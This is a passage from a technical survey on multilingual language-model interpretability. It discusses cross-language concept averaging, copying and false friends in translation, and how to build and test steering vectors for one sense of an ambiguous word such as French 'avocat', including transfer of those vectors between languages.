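A different person labelled the answers in each output language, covering all the concepts in English and Chinese and 111 in Russian. To measure agreement, all three also labelled the same 120 English answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but a test on English answers doesn't show how reliable the Russian and Chinese labels are.

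Broader terms were more common than narrower ones, which fits the idea that an imprecise state leads to a more general word. Terms of the same kind were also fairly common. Russian had more errors in grammatical form, probably because its words have more forms. In the last phase of training, exact matches increased while synonyms stayed level, so the states seem to have become more specific.

None of these labels covers a correct translation of the wrong sense. If the expected word is *attorney* and the model answers *avocado*, the answer counts as wrong, even though both words translate *avocat*. The labels therefore can't show how many errors came from choosing another sense of the word.

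### How averaging changes the choice of sense

Körner and colleagues read the model's answers and compared them with the dataset's to find which sense of a word the model had picked. In ordinary translation from French, the model gave *woman* for *femme* where the dataset expected *wife*. Comparing patched answers with the dataset in the same way produced the three examples most relevant to a sense vector.

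| Word | Ordinary translation | With the averaged concept |
|---|---|---|
| French *avocat* | *avocado* | *attorney* |
| Spanish *mañana* | *morning* | *tomorrow* |
| French *tour* | *tour* (copied) | *tower* |

The researchers attribute the first two changes to mixing languages. Averaging over many languages tends to remove a double meaning that exists in one of them and leave the sense that most of them share. The majority vote that Dumas and colleagues described can therefore select a word's sense as well as correct a poorly represented word.

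This weakens the claim that averaging improves translation. *Avocado* is a valid translation of *avocat*, and *morning* is a valid translation of *mañana*, so a model that switches to the sense the dataset expects scores higher without translating better. The study gives examples of such switches but doesn't count them, so we can't tell how much of the overall gain they explain. The effect is probably smaller for the picturable nouns in the original averaging experiment, which have clearer translations.

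This objection does not weaken the claim that languages share concepts. For translation from French to English, the averages came from Spanish, Mandarin, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. To produce *attorney* from them, the model must be able to use a concept from those languages when it writes English. This is true whether its ordinary translation of *avocat* was right or wrong.

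The examples provide less evidence about steering than they seem to, because the patch never changed how the model interprets *avocat*. The patched prompt contains a different French word, and the researchers compare its answer with an ordinary translation of *avocat*. Likewise, the word to translate in the patched prompt for TOWER was not *tour*, so the model had no opportunity to copy it. A sense vector has a harder task, because the ambiguous word or an open context is still in the prompt.

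### A worked example of the average

An invented example shows how a majority of languages can settle the sense. Suppose each state is a weighted sum of two senses. One language's word is evenly split between them, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, while the words in four other languages have only the first sense. The average over the five languages has these weights:

first sense: (0.5 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 0.9

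second sense: (0.5 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 0.1

The split has gone from even to nine to one, although each individual state is the same. If the researcher leaves out the ambiguous language, as Körner and colleagues did with French, the weights are 1 and 0.

Real hidden states may not behave like this. The model may already have settled on one sense of the ambiguous word, so its state need not be a mixture. Some languages may have longer state vectors than others and so count for more in the average. The sum also leaves out the interaction between concept and language. The later layers are not linear, so a weight of 0.1 does not mean the model will choose the second sense 10% of the time.

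A researcher who wants an average for one sense of a word should use languages that have a clearly different word for the other sense. German uses *Morgen* for "morning" and *morgen* for "tomorrow", so adding German to an average that includes Spanish *mañana* might do little to separate the two senses.

### Copying and false friends

*Tour* poses a different problem from *avocat*, because the model may not have chosen a sense at all. In ordinary translation from French to English, EuroLLM also copied *coin* instead of translating it as *corner*, and copied *course* where the dataset's answer was *racing*. It could have treated these as the English words or just repeated the letters.

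In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) studied how copying develops. They trained a 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on nine languages. Half of the data was in English, and they did not deliberately include translations. They saved the model every 185 million tokens, up to about 37 billion, and tested it on single-word translations of 100 concepts across 72 language pairs.

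The model learned to copy words before it learned to translate them. After 9.5 billion tokens, it could repeat a word correctly 94.1% of the time. Between about 7 and 15 billion tokens, it copied in up to 56.3% of its answers to the translation task. At first it often repeated a word from the examples in the prompt, but later it more often repeated the word it had to translate. It first translated words that share no tokens with their translations at around 11 billion tokens. Copying then declined, and translation accuracy reached 32.1% by the end of training.

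Copying is a reasonable strategy early on, because most words spelled the same in two languages also mean the same thing. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* lists 2,806 friends and 511 false friends in Dutch and English, so copying would be right for about 85% of these words. Copying fails on false friends, and it can also fail when two words share only their first token. When asked to translate German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") into French, the new model copied *irr* and completed it as *irréparable* ("irreparable") instead of writing *erroné*.

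Körner, Matveev and colleagues traced much of the copying of source words to the lower layers. Doubling a small group of parameters in layers 0–2 nearly tripled copying in the final model. Halving them reduced copying. It also lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points, mostly on words where copying gives the right answer. Parameters in layers 6–9 seem to affect which word the model copies.

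The ability to translate without copying depends more on the middle layers. To see when it develops, the researchers combined the final model's bottom and top layers with middle layers from earlier in training. With middle layers taken after 18.8 billion tokens of training, the combined model reached 90% of the final accuracy. EuroLLM's first available version had already seen roughly 48 billion tokens, so the earlier study would have missed when its shared concepts began to form if they developed as quickly.

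The study did not test false friends separately. Only 4.4% of its word pairs had the same spelling and meaning, and none of the example translations in the prompts repeated a word, which may have discouraged copying. Its results suggest how errors such as *coin* arise, but they don't show how often a fully trained model makes them.

Asking a model directly whether two words mean the same thing is a poor alternative. Tanwar and colleagues found that BLOOMZ correctly classified 90% of false friends as having different meanings, but it was right about only 21.9% of cognates and 9.8% of translations with unrelated spellings. We would expect this pattern from a model that nearly always answers "different". Models also did about 15 times better on false friends with slightly different spellings than on identically spelled ones.

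Translating into a third language can distinguish copying from a wrong choice of sense. If the model translates French *coin* into German, *Ecke* ("corner") is correct, *Münze* (a coin) shows that it used the English meaning, and *coin* suggests that it copied the word. Researchers should run this check before steering, because a vector could change the English translation from *coin* to *corner* by suppressing copying rather than changing the sense.

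## Building a steering vector for one sense

To build a sense vector for *avocat* by subtracting averages, a researcher needs two sets of hidden states that differ in the word's sense and in as little else as possible. Most of the work goes into choosing the examples, because any other consistent difference between the two sets ends up in the vector too.

### The mean-difference recipe

Suppose D_L is a set of French sentences in which *avocat* means a lawyer, and D_A is a set in which it means the fruit. If h_j(x) is the state after layer j at the chosen token of sentence x, the vector is

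v_j = (average of h_j(x) over D_L) − (average of h_j(x) over D_A)

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Write or collect sentences for each sense, with the clue before the word. *Il a appelé un avocat* ("he called a lawyer") and *il a mangé un avocat* ("he ate an avocado") differ in only one word.
2. Run the model on every sentence and save the state at the last token of *avocat* after each layer.
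3. Subtract the averages, which gives one candidate vector per layer.
4. Add each candidate to a separate set of prompts at several strengths. Keep the layer and strength that change the log-odds of the two senses most while the text stays fluent.
5. Measure the final result on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

A small number of sentences can be enough. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an AI agent writes 25 minimal-pair sentences for each concept and takes the mean difference. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, used 144 examples per concept, half of them negative.

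Step 4 needs its own prompts because more strength isn't always better. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, choosing the best strength on five and scoring it on the other five. With every method, responses followed the instruction less well as the strength increased. In the earlier layers they tested, the concept also became less noticeable beyond a certain strength.

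If no matched counterexamples exist, a common substitute is to subtract the average of the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) explains. For a word with two senses, this gives the same direction but a shorter vector. If a share p of the sentences are about lawyers, the overall average is p μ_L + (1 − p) μ_A, so

μ_L − μ_all = (1 − p)(μ_L − μ_A)

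When 95% of the sentences use the lawyer sense, the vector is only a twentieth as long, so small errors in the averages distort it more. *Waldeinsamkeit* has no second sense to subtract. Sentences with *Einsamkeit* (ordinary solitude) are a better contrast for it than general German text, because subtracting them removes the meaning the two words share.

### What enters the vector by accident

Four accidental differences are especially likely with *avocat*.

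| Difference | How it could arise | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Court reports have longer sentences than recipes | Match the lengths |
| Format | Recipes use lists and commands | Use the same sentence frames |
| Topic | Lawyer sentences mention courts, fruit sentences mention food | Mix topics within each sense |
| Language | Lawyer sentences are French, fruit sentences are English | Subtract within each language |

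Topic is the hardest factor to control because readers usually rely on it to work out which sense applies. A researcher can still pair each sense with the other's usual topic, by writing about a judge eating an *avocat* (avocado) in court or a chef hiring an *avocat* (lawyer) for his restaurant. If half the sentences for each sense are set in court and half in a restaurant, the setting largely cancels in the subtraction.

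Wu and colleagues used a similar idea to make their detection test harder. For each concept, they found related words with several senses and had a language model write texts that use these words in a sense that doesn't fit the concept. They used these "hard negatives" only for evaluation, but for a sense vector they belong in the construction data too, because the vector is meant to separate the senses of one word.

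Avoiding an unwanted component in a steering vector is safer than removing it afterwards. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) tested removal on mean-difference vectors for four emotions in a speech model. One shared direction accounted for 61–64% of the vectors' combined squared length at the three layers reported. Removing it made the angry and happy vectors easy to tell apart (at layer 24 their cosine similarity fell from 0.69 to −0.56), but the angry vector then had a success rate of only 0.016, lower than with no steering. The shared direction had carried much of what made the voice sound angry. Removing everything related to law from a lawyer vector could weaken it in the same way.

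### Borrowing the contrast from another language

When one language uses the same word for two senses, another language with a separate word for each can supply the contrast. *Trans-gram, Fast Cross-lingual Word-embeddings* shows this with static embeddings. The method places words from 21 languages in a single space, using European Parliament sentences paired with their English translations and no French-Italian sentence pairs.

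To isolate the railway sense of French *train* from the progressive *en train de*, the researchers used Italian *sta*, which forms the progressive. They computed

v = *train* (French) − *sta* (Italian)

and looked up the nearest Polish words before and after the subtraction.

| Rank | Nearest to *train* | Nearest to *train* − *sta* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *obecnie* (now) | *pociąg* (train) |
| 2 | *pociąg* (train) | *pociągu* (train) |
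| 3 | *kiedy* (when) | *kolejową* (railway) |
| 4 | *pociągu* (train) | *perony* (platforms) |
| 5 | *tym* (this) | *torów* (tracks) |

The subtraction increased the number of words about railways among the ten nearest from three to eight. Shared spelling can't explain the change because Polish is a third language.

The weighted-sum formula for static embeddings explains why this works. Suppose *train* is an even mixture of its two uses and *sta* is purely progressive. Then

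*train* − *sta* ≈ (0.5 RAILWAY + 0.5 PROGRESSIVE) − PROGRESSIVE = 0.5 RAILWAY − 0.5 PROGRESSIVE

The subtraction removes twice as much of the progressive sense as was there. This does little harm in a search for nearby words, but a steering vector built this way would push the text away from the progressive. Subtracting half of *sta* would leave only the railway sense. The study gives only this example and does not measure how often the method works.

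*You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps* (2018) finds a word's most frequent sense by comparing each sense's vector with three other vectors, one of which represents the word's most frequent translation. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) describes each sense of an ambiguous word by a few directions (fewer than five in its examples) in an image generator's text encodings. It uses these directions to estimate one vector per sense, which can be used to edit the word's encoding.

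In Trans-gram, training places translations close together, so a word's position depends little on its language. A language model's hidden states contain much more information about which language a word is in, so subtracting hidden states across languages is risky.

### Sense and language on two axes

In a simplified example of the problem, the first coordinate is the sense (1 for lawyer, −1 for avocado) and the second is the language (1 for French, −1 for English).

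| | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Avocado | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

There are four ways to subtract an avocado state from a lawyer state.

| Subtraction | Vector | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| French lawyer − French avocado | (2, 0) | Sense |
| English lawyer − English avocado | (2, 0) | Sense |
| French lawyer − English avocado | (2, 2) | Sense, and language towards French |
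| English lawyer − French avocado | (2, −2) | Sense, and language towards English |

An English prompt that leaves the sense open is at (0, −1). Adding half of (2, 0) moves it to (1, −1), the point for the English lawyer sense. Adding half of (2, 2) moves it to (1, 0), midway between the languages. Adding all of (2, 2) moves it to (2, 1), and the model may start writing French. It could then answer *avocat*, which would not reveal the sense.

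The error in the vector (2, −2) is harder to notice. When tested on English text, the vector pushes the output towards English, so the output looks normal and the researcher may conclude that the vector changes only the sense. A test on German text would reveal the error, because the same vector could turn the text into English.

A researcher who builds a sense vector by subtracting across languages also accidentally adds a language vector to it, and that language vector is likely to be effective. Subtracting the average state in one language from the average in another is a standard way to build a language vector, and *LangFIR* (2026) includes it as a baseline. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language steering, this simple difference did better than more elaborate statistical methods.

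### The balanced design

The solution is to subtract within each language first and then average the results. For k languages,

v = (1/k) × [ (μ_L,1 − μ_A,1) + … + (μ_L,k − μ_A,k) ]

where μ_L,ℓ is the average lawyer state in language ℓ, and μ_A,ℓ the average avocado state. As in the section on shared concepts, each of these averages can be written as a concept part, a language part and an interaction, μ_C,ℓ = z_C + z_ℓ + e_C,ℓ. Substituting this gives

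v = (z_L − z_A) + (average over languages of e_L,ℓ − e_A,ℓ)

Each subtraction cancels the language part z_ℓ. Averaging the differences then reduces the interaction, which is the reason to use more than one language.

Pooling all the examples doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 80% of the lawyer sentences are French and 20% English, and the avocado sentences have the opposite mix. In the two-axis example, the averages are (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6), and their difference is (2, 1.2), which includes more than half of the language shift. Subtracting within each language avoids this even if one language has many more sentences than the others.

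Mathewson provides evidence that language offsets are large and mostly removable, at least in the translation model NLLB-200. He divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between languages for the same concept. For words on their own, the ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 that random labels give. Subtracting each language's average state raised it to 2.46. Subtracting one concept's state from another's in the same language removes the same offset. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* uses the same arithmetic to isolate the language instead of the content.

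The closest experiment to a balanced sense vector is about sentiment. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) built vectors from lists of positive and negative words without surrounding sentences. They compared English lists with lists pooled over 11 languages, in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The pooled vectors worked better for most languages with little or moderate training data, while single-language lists worked better for languages a model had specialised in.

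Laurent and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of pooling to vector length. English vectors were long enough to overwhelm the more compact representations of low-resource languages, and pooling made them shorter. A shorter vector is a weaker intervention at the same α, so an experiment on *avocat* should rescale the French and multilingual vectors to the same length before comparing them. Otherwise, we can't tell whether any advantage of the multilingual vector comes from a better direction or just from a weaker intervention.

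The balanced design also creates a problem for *avocat*. In French, both sets of sentences contain the same word, so the spelling largely cancels out. German and Spanish have different words for the lawyer and the avocado, and the difference between those words enters the vector. Averaging over several languages dilutes these differences, but a vector built only from French sentences avoids them.

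The construction data also has to exclude the test language. If a vector tested in English was built partly from English sentences, its success is weak evidence of transfer between languages. A sensible choice is to build one vector from French alone and another from French, German and Spanish, then test both in English.

### AutoLexSteer's clue lists

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, automate the choice of examples for steering between related English words. Their method takes its format from the game Hangman. To steer from TREASURY to BANK, it gives the model two prompts of the form "Guess the word from these clues":

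- money, finance, teller, account (for BANK)
- money, finance, bonds, reserve (for TREASURY)

Each pair of prompts consists of two lists of clues. The clues that appear in both lists keep the prompts on the same topic, and the remaining clues distinguish the two words. The steering vector is the difference between the model's states at the final token of each prompt, averaged over many pairs.

The researchers chose 15 target nouns, from *bank* and *clinic* to *guilt* and *luck*. They found related source words in WordNet and had GPT-4o remove synonyms and words from other domains. For each pair of words, GPT-4o then wrote 500 pairs of clue lists, with two or three shared clues and four or five that fit only one of the words. Four filters reduced these to about 130:

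1. *Word check.* A program removes lists that contain either answer, a variant of it or a close synonym, as well as vague clues such as "thing". It also removes pairs whose lengths differ too much.
2. *Language-model check.* GPT-4o answers six questions about each pair, for example whether the lists are in the same domain and equally difficult. A pair stays only if three separate runs all approve it.
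3. *Separability check.* A linear classifier must be able to tell the two kinds of list apart from the model's own states, with an AUC of at least 0.70.
4. *Duplicate check.* The method merges pairs whose lists for the target overlap by more than 85%.

Wang and colleagues tested what happens without each filter. In these tests, the score should be high on prompts that already suggest the target and low on unrelated prompts.

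| Filters | Target prompts | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.28 | 0.18 |
| Without word check | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Without language-model check | 1.11 | 0.25 |
| Without separability check | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Without duplicate check | 1.26 | 0.19 |

The separability check matters most, because if the model's states hardly differ between the two lists, the difference of their averages is mostly noise.

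For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers used layer 11 and a strength of 1.7 for every word. They chose these values using 10% of the test sentences. However, an appendix gives layer 9 and a strength of 2.0 as the best values, and the strengths listed for the search don't include 1.7. These discrepancies are a good reason to repeat the search when reusing the method.

### What the AutoLexSteer scores measure

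The test sentences stop just before the word of interest. For the vector from TREASURY to BANK, there are three types:

- *Same concept:* "After comparing loan offers, they visited the"
- *Related concept:* "The government moved public reserves to the"
- *Unrelated concept:* "She booked a routine vaccine appointment at the local"

GPT-4o scored each continuation from 0 (no improvement) to 2 (a clear shift towards the target). Its label of success or failure matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 87% of 200 continuations.

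As a baseline, Wang and colleagues subtracted the two words' input embeddings, rescaled the result to the length of the Hangman vector and added it at the same layer and strength. The average scores for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Vector | Same | Related | Related, unseen source | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, one source word | 1.28 | 0.66 | – | 0.18 |
| Hangman, five source words | 1.46 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
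| Embeddings, one source word | 0.43 | 0.21 | – | 0.24 |
| Embeddings, five source words | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The Hangman vectors also damaged the text much less than the baseline did. With one source word, they raised perplexity by 0.19, 0.13 and 0.08 on the same, related and unrelated sentences, compared with 2.17, 1.71 and 1.42 for the baseline. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar but slightly weaker.

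The score of 1.28 overstates the effect of steering. Wang and colleagues kept a test sentence only if a language model completed it with the intended word in at least three of five samples, so the same-concept sentences favour *bank* even without steering. The related sentences are a better test because the vector has to change *treasury* to *bank*. Their average score was 0.66, between no improvement and a partial one, with 0.88 for BANK and 0.44 for AMBIGUITY. A score for unsteered text would have made these numbers easier to interpret.

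When the researchers added the baseline's embedding difference to "The government moved public reserves to the", the model continued with "bank of the river". With the Hangman vector, it continued with "bank for safekeeping". The input embedding of *bank* is shared by every sense of the word, so it can steer the model towards the right word with the wrong meaning. Hidden states that follow clues about money are more specific to the financial sense. This is only one example, but it is a good reason to build sense vectors from hidden states instead of input embeddings.

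### Averaging over several source words

A vector from TREASURY to BANK worked less well when the model was about to write *lender* or *branch*. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors from five source words to the same target. The average also worked, to some extent, on related words that weren't used to build it. The scores for related sentences aren't quite comparable with those for a single source word, because the new test set covers all five source words.

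The researchers suggest that related concepts share a local region of the model's space. For BANK, CLINIC and GUILT, the vectors from different sources had cosine similarities of about 0.3 to 0.4. But there is a simpler explanation, because every vector for BANK ends at the same target. Suppose b, t and l are what is particular to *bank*, *treasury* and *lender*, all equally long and unrelated. Then the vectors b − t and b − l have a cosine similarity of

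b·b / (|b − t| |b − l|) = 1/2

The shared target alone would therefore give a similarity of 0.5, which is higher than the researchers found. The shared target could also explain why the average works on new words, since averaging keeps b and reduces the rest. A vector built from unrelated words, such as VIOLIN to BANK, could test this explanation. If it also turns *mortgage* into *bank*, the generalisation does not depend on related sources.

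### From related words to senses of one word

AutoLexSteer steers between different English words, so it does not test whether a vector can separate the senses of one ambiguous word. The researchers deliberately chose targets for which one WordNet sense accounts for at least 70% of uses. They treat even *bank* as a financial institution throughout. They also note that the method's dependence on WordNet and sense definitions limits it to languages with good lexical resources.

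The format could be adapted to *avocat*, although no one seems to have tried it. One French list might contain *tribunal* ("court"), *client* and *procès* ("trial"), and the other *noyau* ("stone"), *salade* and *mûr* ("ripe"). The answer to both is *avocat*. Because the next word is the same, a difference between the final states should depend more on meaning than it does with the English pairs, where the vector can include the difference between the two answers.

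Two of the filters would need changes. The second requires both lists to be in the same domain, which is impossible for most unrelated senses. The third would be too easy to pass, because a classifier could separate law from food without detecting anything about *avocat*. Adding crossed clues, such as a lawyer who works for a restaurant, would make the check more informative. The researcher should also confirm that the model outputs *avocat* in response to both lists.

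### Probes and sparse autoencoder features

Another way to find a direction is to train a *linear probe*, a classifier that distinguishes the two senses from hidden states. Its weights form a vector that can be added like any other. Wu and colleagues compared the main methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They tested whether each method can detect a concept in a text, and whether it can make the model write fluently about the concept while still following an instruction.

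| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

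The probe detects concepts as well as the mean difference does, but steers less than half as well. A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the examples, which need not be the direction in which they differ on average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) shows a case where two sets of states overlap considerably along the mean-difference line, but a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

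A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the lawyer and avocado states differ by (2, 0) on average, where the first coordinate is the sense and the second is formality. Within each group, both coordinates have a variance of 5 and a covariance of 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. The best linear separator multiplies the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

w = (1/9) × [ 5 −4 ; −4 5 ] × (2, 0) = (10/9, −8/9)

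The classifier's direction w points along (5, −4). Subtracting formality helps the classifier because it cancels variation that the two coordinates share. The groups are about 1.5 standard deviations apart along w, compared with 0.9 along the mean difference. But adding w to a hidden state also makes the text much less formal, which is unrelated to the lawyer sense. A probe can still help choose which layer to steer. Laurent and colleagues ranked layers by how well a probe detected sentiment in each, then used the mean difference as the steering vector.

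A vector trained to steer can steer well but detect its concept poorly. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained shift scored 0.867 for steering on the AxBench concepts, close to the 0.914 of a LoRA trained for comparison, but its detection AUC was only 0.571, barely above chance. The details of training matter a great deal, since a vector that Wu and colleagues trained directly for steering scored just 0.026. A trained vector can also succeed in many more ways than a mean difference can. If it makes the model write "lawyer" more often, it may do so by promoting that word directly, without using the model's own distinction between the senses.

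One advantage of sparse autoencoder features is that researchers can inspect them before steering. Their low scores in AxBench may partly reflect poor labels, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. These features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the LoRA in AxBench, but less well than prompting. The comparison isn't exact, because the LoRA score comes from a different set of concepts, and the tags were simple enough to make prompting more successful too.

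A feature that responds to a sense may have little effect on what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that respond to the input from those that affect the output, and recommends steering with the latter. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered for features that affect the output, but omitting the filter made only a modest difference.

For *avocat*, the mean difference is the best starting point because it needs few examples and no training. If a feature for LAWYER stays inactive for the fruit, the researcher can compare its direction with the mean difference, then scale both vectors to the same length and test each one. If only the mean difference changes the output, the feature may detect the sense without controlling it. When the feature is the only one that works, the mean difference probably contains too much from the example sentences that is unrelated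 to the sense.

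## Applying a sense vector in another language

A search of preprints found no experiment in which researchers built a vector for one sense of a word in one language and then tried it in a language that lacks that sense or word. A workshop paper or forum post may still describe one. The closest published attempt is in *Trans-gram, Fast Cross-lingual Word-embeddings*, which subtracts *sta* from *train* and looks up nearby Polish words. However, it uses static embeddings, so no model generates text, and Polish has an ordinary word for a train.

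What follows is therefore nearby evidence. The largest study carries a style of writing, rather than a word sense, from one language to another.

### Carrying metaphor between languages

In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on metaphor, simile, idiom, irony and sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Some combinations of language and figure of speech lacked suitable data, so the simile tests cover only English and Chinese.

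For each language and category of figurative language, the researchers averaged the last token's hidden state over up to 500 figurative examples and subtracted the average for literal image captions in the same language. They scaled the difference to a fixed length and added it at one layer, at every token of the prompt. The prompts asked the model to continue a literal sentence and never mentioned figurative language. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether each continuation contained figurative language of the intended category.

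A direction significantly raised the rate in 74 of 96 combinations of model, language and category when applied in the language it came from. The paper's appendix, which leaves out simile, reports 61 of 88. The significance tests compare steered text only with unsteered text, although the introduction describes the 74 as wins over random vectors too. Random vectors left the rate close to its unsteered level on average, so disturbing the model arbitrarily doesn't explain the gains.

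To test transfer, Liu and colleagues applied each direction, unadjusted, to prompts in the other languages. Over 408 comparisons, the average rate rose from 12.1% to 20.4%.

| Category | Comparisons | Unsteered | Steered | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 120 | 32.2% | 49.4% | 93 | 4 |
| Idiom | 120 | 5.8% | 11.4% | 72 | 0 |
| Irony | 120 | 2.6% | 7.7% | 58 | 0 |
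| Sarcasm | 48 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10 | 2 |
| All | 408 | 12.1% | 20.4% | 233 | 6 |

Simile rose by 15.7 points on average, but this average covers only eight comparisons. The 408 comparisons reuse 88 directions and the same sets of prompts, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Asking for the category directly worked much better than steering with directions from other languages. Asking produced the category 51.2% of the time in Qwen3 8B and 87.4% in Ministral 3 8B, compared with 20.0% and 26.4% for steering.

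This is good evidence that a difference between hidden states in one language can change what a model writes in another. It is weaker evidence about word senses, because any metaphor counts as a success, while a vector for the lawyer sense of *avocat* has to steer the model to one particular meaning.

### Good sources and good targets

Some languages supplied effective directions but responded poorly to them. The gains below are averages across the four models, calculated from the published figures for metaphor, idiom and irony, the categories that all six languages share.

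| Language | Average gain as source (points) | Average gain as target (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.7 | 1.9 |
| Italian | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| Chinese | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| Spanish | 7.3 | 9.7 |
| German | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| English | 6.4 | 12.2 |

Directions taken from Bengali transferred best, but Bengali was the hardest language to steer with directions from other languages. In Qwen3 8B, those directions slightly lowered the Bengali rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's ability to write figuratively in the target language limits transfer. The judge was also less reliable in Bengali, especially for metaphor, so it may have missed some successes.

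English was the weakest source of vectors here, although English vectors generally worked best in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. The difference may come from the data, because that study used sentences on the same topics in every language, while the figurative examples here came from a different collection for each language.

For *avocat*, this means a vector that fails from French to English could still work in the opposite direction, so the researcher should try both. A failure in a language the model writes badly is also weak evidence about whether the two languages share the concept.

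### Combining and removing other languages' directions

If the directions for metaphor share something across languages, their average should also work. Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from every language except the target and scaled the result to the same length as before. This average raised the rate above the unsteered level in 77 of 88 cases. It did better than the target language's own direction in 42 cases, equally well in 4 and worse in 42.

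They also removed the shared part from the target language's own direction. If v is that direction and m is the average of the others, both of length 1, what remains is

r = v − (v · m) m

which they scaled back to length 1 and applied in the same way. Averaged over categories, r did worse than v for every language in every model. The results for metaphor in Qwen3 8B show how much this varies.

| Target language | Own direction (v) | Average of the others (m) | Own direction without the shared part (r) |
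|---|---|---|---|
| English | +29.6 | +53.8 | −7.6 |
| Spanish | +15.0 | +46.6 | −8.8 |
| German | +15.0 | +45.0 | −1.4 |
| Chinese | +37.2 | +39.6 | +30.4 |
| Italian | +55.8 | +27.8 | +48.0 |
| Bengali | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.2 |

In English, Spanish and German, the whole effect depends on the shared part, and the average of the other languages' directions works much better than the language's own direction. In Chinese and Italian, most of the effect remains after the shared part is removed, so the paper's claim that removing the shared representation "fundamentally cripples" steering is too strong.

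A French sense vector could behave like either group. Before testing it in English, a researcher can build vectors for the same contrast in Spanish and German, average them, and remove that average from the French vector. If the remainder still steers French text but has no effect on English text, much of the French vector works only in French.

### How much of the effect is about metaphor

One control experiment raises doubts about what the languages share. For each target category, Liu and colleagues built a second average from the directions for the wrong categories. To produce metaphors, for example, they averaged the directions for idiom, irony and sarcasm. They tested these averages in English and Chinese with 100 prompts per combination.

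| Model | Unsteered | Right category | Wrong categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14.9% | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.0% | 28.6% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 20.1% | 25.5% | 25.4% |
| Average | 16.1% | 25.3% | 22.8% |

On average, the wrong categories produced 73% of the gain. In Llama and Ministral, using the right category rather than a wrong one made almost no difference. Much of what transfers may therefore be a general push away from plain description, since all the directions start from image captions.

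Taking the literal examples from the same collection as the figurative ones gave mixed results. In Qwen3 8B, within one language, the average gain for metaphor fell from +5.8 points to −1.8, while the gain for irony rose from +2.3 to +13.5. In a small pilot, the researchers instead used 50 sentence pairs, each matching a metaphor such as "His words were daggers to her heart" with a literal sentence of roughly the same meaning. The direction from Chinese pairs raised the English metaphor rate from 30% to 83%, and the direction from English pairs raised the Chinese rate from 49% to 83%. The pilot covers only one model and one category, but it supports building vectors from closely matched examples.

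A sense vector needs a similar control. Suppose a French vector for the lawyer sense of *avocat* makes "lawyer" more likely in English. The researcher can build a second French vector from *juge* ("judge") minus *mangue* ("mango") and scale it to the same length. If the second vector makes "lawyer" more likely by the same amount, the part that transferred is probably the general topic of law.

Steering also damaged the text. In Qwen3 8B, the share of continuations that the judge rated as mostly incoherent or worse rose from 1.5% to 20.9% when the direction came from another language. The share that had the category and were at least partly coherent still rose, from 8.5% to 17.9%. In a test within English, raising the strength from 1 to 2 reduced the metaphor rate from 65.0% to 45.5% and left 70.1% of the rated continuations with low coherence. A strength that works in one language may therefore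 need adjusting for another.

### Keeping the output language fixed

A French vector for the sense "lawyer" should make an English text more about lawyers while leaving it in English. Liu and colleagues' main scores don't record the language of the output, so they can't show how often a vector changed that language.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) provides a little evidence that the prompt can determine the language while the vector determines the task. It injects vectors for relations such as antonymy into Llama 3.1 70B and also tests them on prompts in other languages. The effect varied across layers much as it did on the original prompts, but accuracy was lower. The paper suggests that the vector strengthens the instruction to give an antonym, while the prompt supplies the instruction to write in Spanish. But a relation applies to many words, so this does not show that a vector for one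 word sense would behave the same way.

A researcher can estimate how much language a sense vector contains by comparing it with a language vector built from translations. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* gives a method. Each sample joins six questions and their answers in English, with a parallel version in the other language. The researchers average the hidden states over all the tokens in each version and then compute

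u = average over samples of ( h_other language − h_English )

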